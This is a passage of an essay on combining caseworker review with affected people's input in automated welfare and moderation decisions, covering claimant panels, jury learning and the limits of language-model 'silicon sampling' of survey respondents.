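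The two kinds of error are also less distinct than they appear in the arithmetic. If the office matches payroll records by name without checking dates of birth, the man with the common name is probably one of many people affected. A reviewer can correct each mismatch as a case error, but the office could prevent most of them by changing how it matches records. Claimants who compared their letters in a meeting might notice the pattern before any reviewer did. Reviewers may see "travel refund" on payslips every day and recognise the problem with the rule long before anyone consults claimants, though they can't change it.

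### Both safeguards on one system

These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would have to count what each safeguard finds on the same system. De Troya and colleagues come fairly close in their study of Avola, the Dutch welfare software. They look at both caseworkers' review and outsiders' criticism, but do not measure how many mistakes either catches.

The hypothetical scenarios show how review and consultation could both fail for the same reason. A caseworker accepts a wrong recommendation, and the claimant's complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case, so nobody asks the contractor to correct the software. An ombudsman who then investigates finds that the assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights mentions "legal tests" without specifying them. The assessment was supposed to prompt discussion with citizens and civil society, but the municipality did not have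 the capacity to organise it.

A benefits office could compare reviewers with claimants by giving a group of each the same 200 files, with 20 planted case errors and three questionable rules, and counting what each group reports. The files would have to be fictitious to protect real claimants' privacy. The test would also show whether claimants spot case errors that reviewers miss, which the arithmetic above assumes they never do.

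### Panels, records and audits

One way to combine review and consultation is to let affected people set the criteria and have reviewers apply them. A panel of claimants might decide that repayment of a documented expense is not income, but a flat allowance is. The reviewer would then check whether the care worker's payment matches her petrol receipts. This uses claimants' knowledge of what the money is for and the reviewer's access to the file. It would also prevent many of the 50 wrong payments, provided the software still sent doubtful travel payments to a reviewer.

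*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes something similar for humanitarian aid. Participants respond in one of six languages to 27 dilemmas about who should get scarce help, and a small model learns how they weigh seven criteria. It then ranks households in a queue, and a person makes the decisions. The software is not allowed to reject anyone by itself.

AllotNet learns eight sets of weights and mixes them according to the information it has about each participant, rather than simply averaging all the participants. Nowak cites a 2023 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues about single reward models. If people's choices depend on circumstances that aren't in its inputs, such a model in effect takes a Borda count across those circumstances and may favour an option that harms a minority.

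So far this is a design and not evidence about consultation. Nowak trained the model on 5.6 million synthetic sessions with preferences planted in advance, and it passed all 16 tests of whether it could recover them. The only real responses came from 12 people, and Nowak set those responses aside as internal testing. The seven criteria are secret until August 2030 so that knowing them doesn't influence participants' answers. This may be good experimental practice, but it prevents people from objecting to the criteria. A person also sets the weights in use, so a deployer could presumably undo what participants had decided. When the money runs out partway down a queue, the remaining households are in effect rejected.

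A second combination is to send override and appeal records to a client council like Amsterdam's. The 60 travel refunds make up 6% of the flags, so each of ten reviewers sharing the work would see about six a month. If the reviewers recorded a reason for every doubtful approval as well as every override, the council would see all 60 in one line of a monthly table. Appeals alone would show the pattern more slowly, because only about seven of the 60 claimants would appeal each month at the Medicare Advantage rate of 11.5%. The office would have to remove names and group rare reasons so that council members could not identify their neighbours.

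These records would cover only people who applied and were flagged. In Togo's Novissi programme, which used mobile phone data to decide who should receive cash, the ranking missed 53% of eligible households in a rural evaluation that Nowak cites. If reviewers had checked only the selected households, their records would not have shown the ones that were missed. A council therefore also needs the power to ask for information that nobody has recorded.

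Affected people could also help choose and audit the reviewers. Two claimants might sit on the hiring panel, and a group of claimants might read a random sample of anonymised decisions each quarter, including approvals. They could also write some of the fictitious cases that the office plants in the queue, so that the test relies less on managers' ideas of what a mistake looks like. Involving claimants in these ways would reduce the reviewer's dependence on her employer, which is her main weakness compared with a judge. However, a reviewer who needs claimants' approval to keep her job has a reason to pay everyone. It seems safer to let claimants examine whether she read the evidence and gave reasons, and to leave individual results to the appeals process.

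Vineis and colleagues cite Maas and Inglés, who argue more broadly that affected people should have power over how an organisation monitors, changes and audits a system, as well as a part in its design. Monitoring takes much more time than a single workshop, so paying people for it would matter even more.

### Predicting a jury's verdict

Reviewers and panels are both too slow for some decisions, such as whether to remove each of millions of online comments. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to apply a chosen group's judgement to cases the group has never seen. Developers normally train software on the label chosen by the majority of raters. Jury learning instead predicts how each rater would judge a new item and lets the deployer choose whose predicted judgements count.

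Gordon and colleagues used a dataset in which 17,280 people rated 107,620 comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 4, with five raters per comment. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed 35.9% of the time. The researchers' model combines a language model that represents the comment with a recommender system, the type of software that predicts which films a viewer will like. It learns from a rater's past ratings and from those of people in the same groups.

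The deployer then fills 12 seats, for example with four Black women and eight people of any background. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and reports the median jury's result. It can also calculate the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the verdict.

Two of the ten raters were seasonal workers, and the chatbot's answers insulted them. If they rate an answer 4 and everyone else rates it 0, the average is 0.8, and the answer passes because only an average of 1 or more counts as toxic. If the deployer gives seasonal workers four of 12 seats, the same ratings average 1.33 and the answer fails. The seasonal workers' view changes the result only because the deployer decided to give them more seats.

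Jury learning predicted individual ratings considerably better than a standard model, reducing the average error from 0.90 to 0.61. A version given each rater's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about the individual rather than their groups, which matters for any attempt to represent people by their demographics. The standard model's error was also much higher for Black raters (1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), and jury learning almost closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

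When 16 moderators of online communities composed juries, they chose 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original dataset contained. Their juries changed an average of 13.6% of the decisions, mostly on comments that divided the raters. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The moderators chose the juries, so the people targeted by the comments still had no say in who judged those comments.

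Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a deployer could choose a jury to get the result it wants, or blame the jury for the deployer's own decision. They suggest publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. A predicted jury also never deliberates, because the model predicts each juror's rating separately. If one juror had explained to the others why a remark about gaps in employment was insulting, some might have changed their minds.

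Later research has extended the idea to language models. Nowak lists reward models from 2024 that learn several sets of preferences instead of one, including those by Chakraborty and by Poddar and colleagues. Two members of the jury learning team, Joon Sung Park and Michael Bernstein, have since used interviews to simulate individual people.

### Replacing participants with simulations

Jury learning needs ratings from real people. Researchers also propose a cheaper method, called silicon sampling, in which they describe a person to a language model and prompt it to answer as that person would. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), for example, simulates how adults with different skills would judge Canada's national AI strategy. A benefits office could create 1,000 simulated claimants in an afternoon and ask them about travel refunds.

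Some results are encouraging. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a study of 57 personal-care surveys in which simulated customers ranked products about 90% as reliably as real people did when asked twice. It also cites a review that found mixed evidence across 25 studies. Simulations tend to do best at estimating how a whole population would answer a familiar question. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that four language models reproduced the overall spread of answers to an American survey quite well when asked directly for percentages.

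Predicting what a particular person thinks is harder. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, then compared simulated answers for each person with their real answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The paper has since been revised to use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

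| How the researchers predicted each person's answers | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A recent model given people's age, sex, race and politics predicted their answers barely better than assuming everyone would give the most common answer. *Conditional Endorsement* repeats an older figure from the same project, that interview-based simulations were 85% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. Such ratios can make a simulation look better than it is, because giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% by the same measure (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

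The interviews helped a lot in predicting people's attitudes, but not their choices in games played for real money. An office should therefore be careful about using simulations to predict what claimants will do, such as whether they will give up on a form. The best simulations also require real people to take part, and an office that interviews a fruit picker for two hours could ask her about the three-month average directly.

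Simulated people also differ too little from one another. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), the standard deviation of opinion in simulated samples was on average only about 24% of the real figure. Chen and colleagues found an apparently opposite problem, in which their models exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real attitudes to gender roles but 60–69% in the simulations.

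The two findings are consistent. If the variance in an attitude is 100, with 10 between political groups and 90 within them, politics explains 10% of the variation. If a model keeps the differences between groups but shrinks the variance within them to 5, politics will appear to explain 10 ÷ 15, or 67%. Members of a group sound more alike, so the group seems to determine what they think. Chen and colleagues found that the models also widened the gaps between groups by two to four times. The models identified the wrong group as feeling most strongly in half of the American comparisons and most of the international ones.

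A simulated sample can match the overall percentages and still leave out some kinds of people. For example, it could contain the right number of people with high summer wages, with no savings and with no fixed address, but nobody with all three, as a real claimant might have. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this by measuring how far real people were from the most similar simulated person across 100 questions. They took the distance that 95% of people fell within and divided it by the equivalent distance between real people. A score of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would.

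The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one American survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on another. Drawing each answer independently at random from the real totals scored 1.16 and 1.25. This comparison somewhat favours the random method, because the random method used the real respondents' data. Larger models and longer prompts sometimes did as well or better, but none beat a simple statistical model that also used the real correlations between questions.

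Part of the cause is probably how developers train language models. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, point out that online text seldom states who wrote it. A text that mentions blindness, for example, may well be by a sighted person. Training also rewards the most likely wording, which discourages unusual answers. In comparisons with 3,200 human participants, models often answered less like members of a group than like outsiders imitating them. When asked for a visually impaired person's view of immigration, GPT-4 talked about being unable to see pictures of the border. These models date from 2023, and newer ones may be less crude, but Park and colleagues still found too little variation with a 2026 model.

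A simulation may estimate the average claimant's opinion of a form fairly well, but it is less accurate about people in unusual circumstances. This matters to the benefits office because it consults people partly to learn about circumstances it has not thought of, which are often unusual. Simulating 10,000 claimants instead of 100 would not correct this, for the same reason that asking more reviewers did not remove their bias.

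Simulations are more useful for preparing a consultation. The office could use them to find confusing questions or list possible objections before it meets claimants. Wang and colleagues accept this kind of use for pilot studies. If the office wants to rely on the answers, it should first ask a random sample of real claimants the same questions and check whether the simulation predicts their answers better than a simple table of past responses. Even an accurate simulation would give claimants no power over the decision. A client council can go to a newspaper or the elected council if the office ignores its advice, but the office can keep a simulation's answers to itself.
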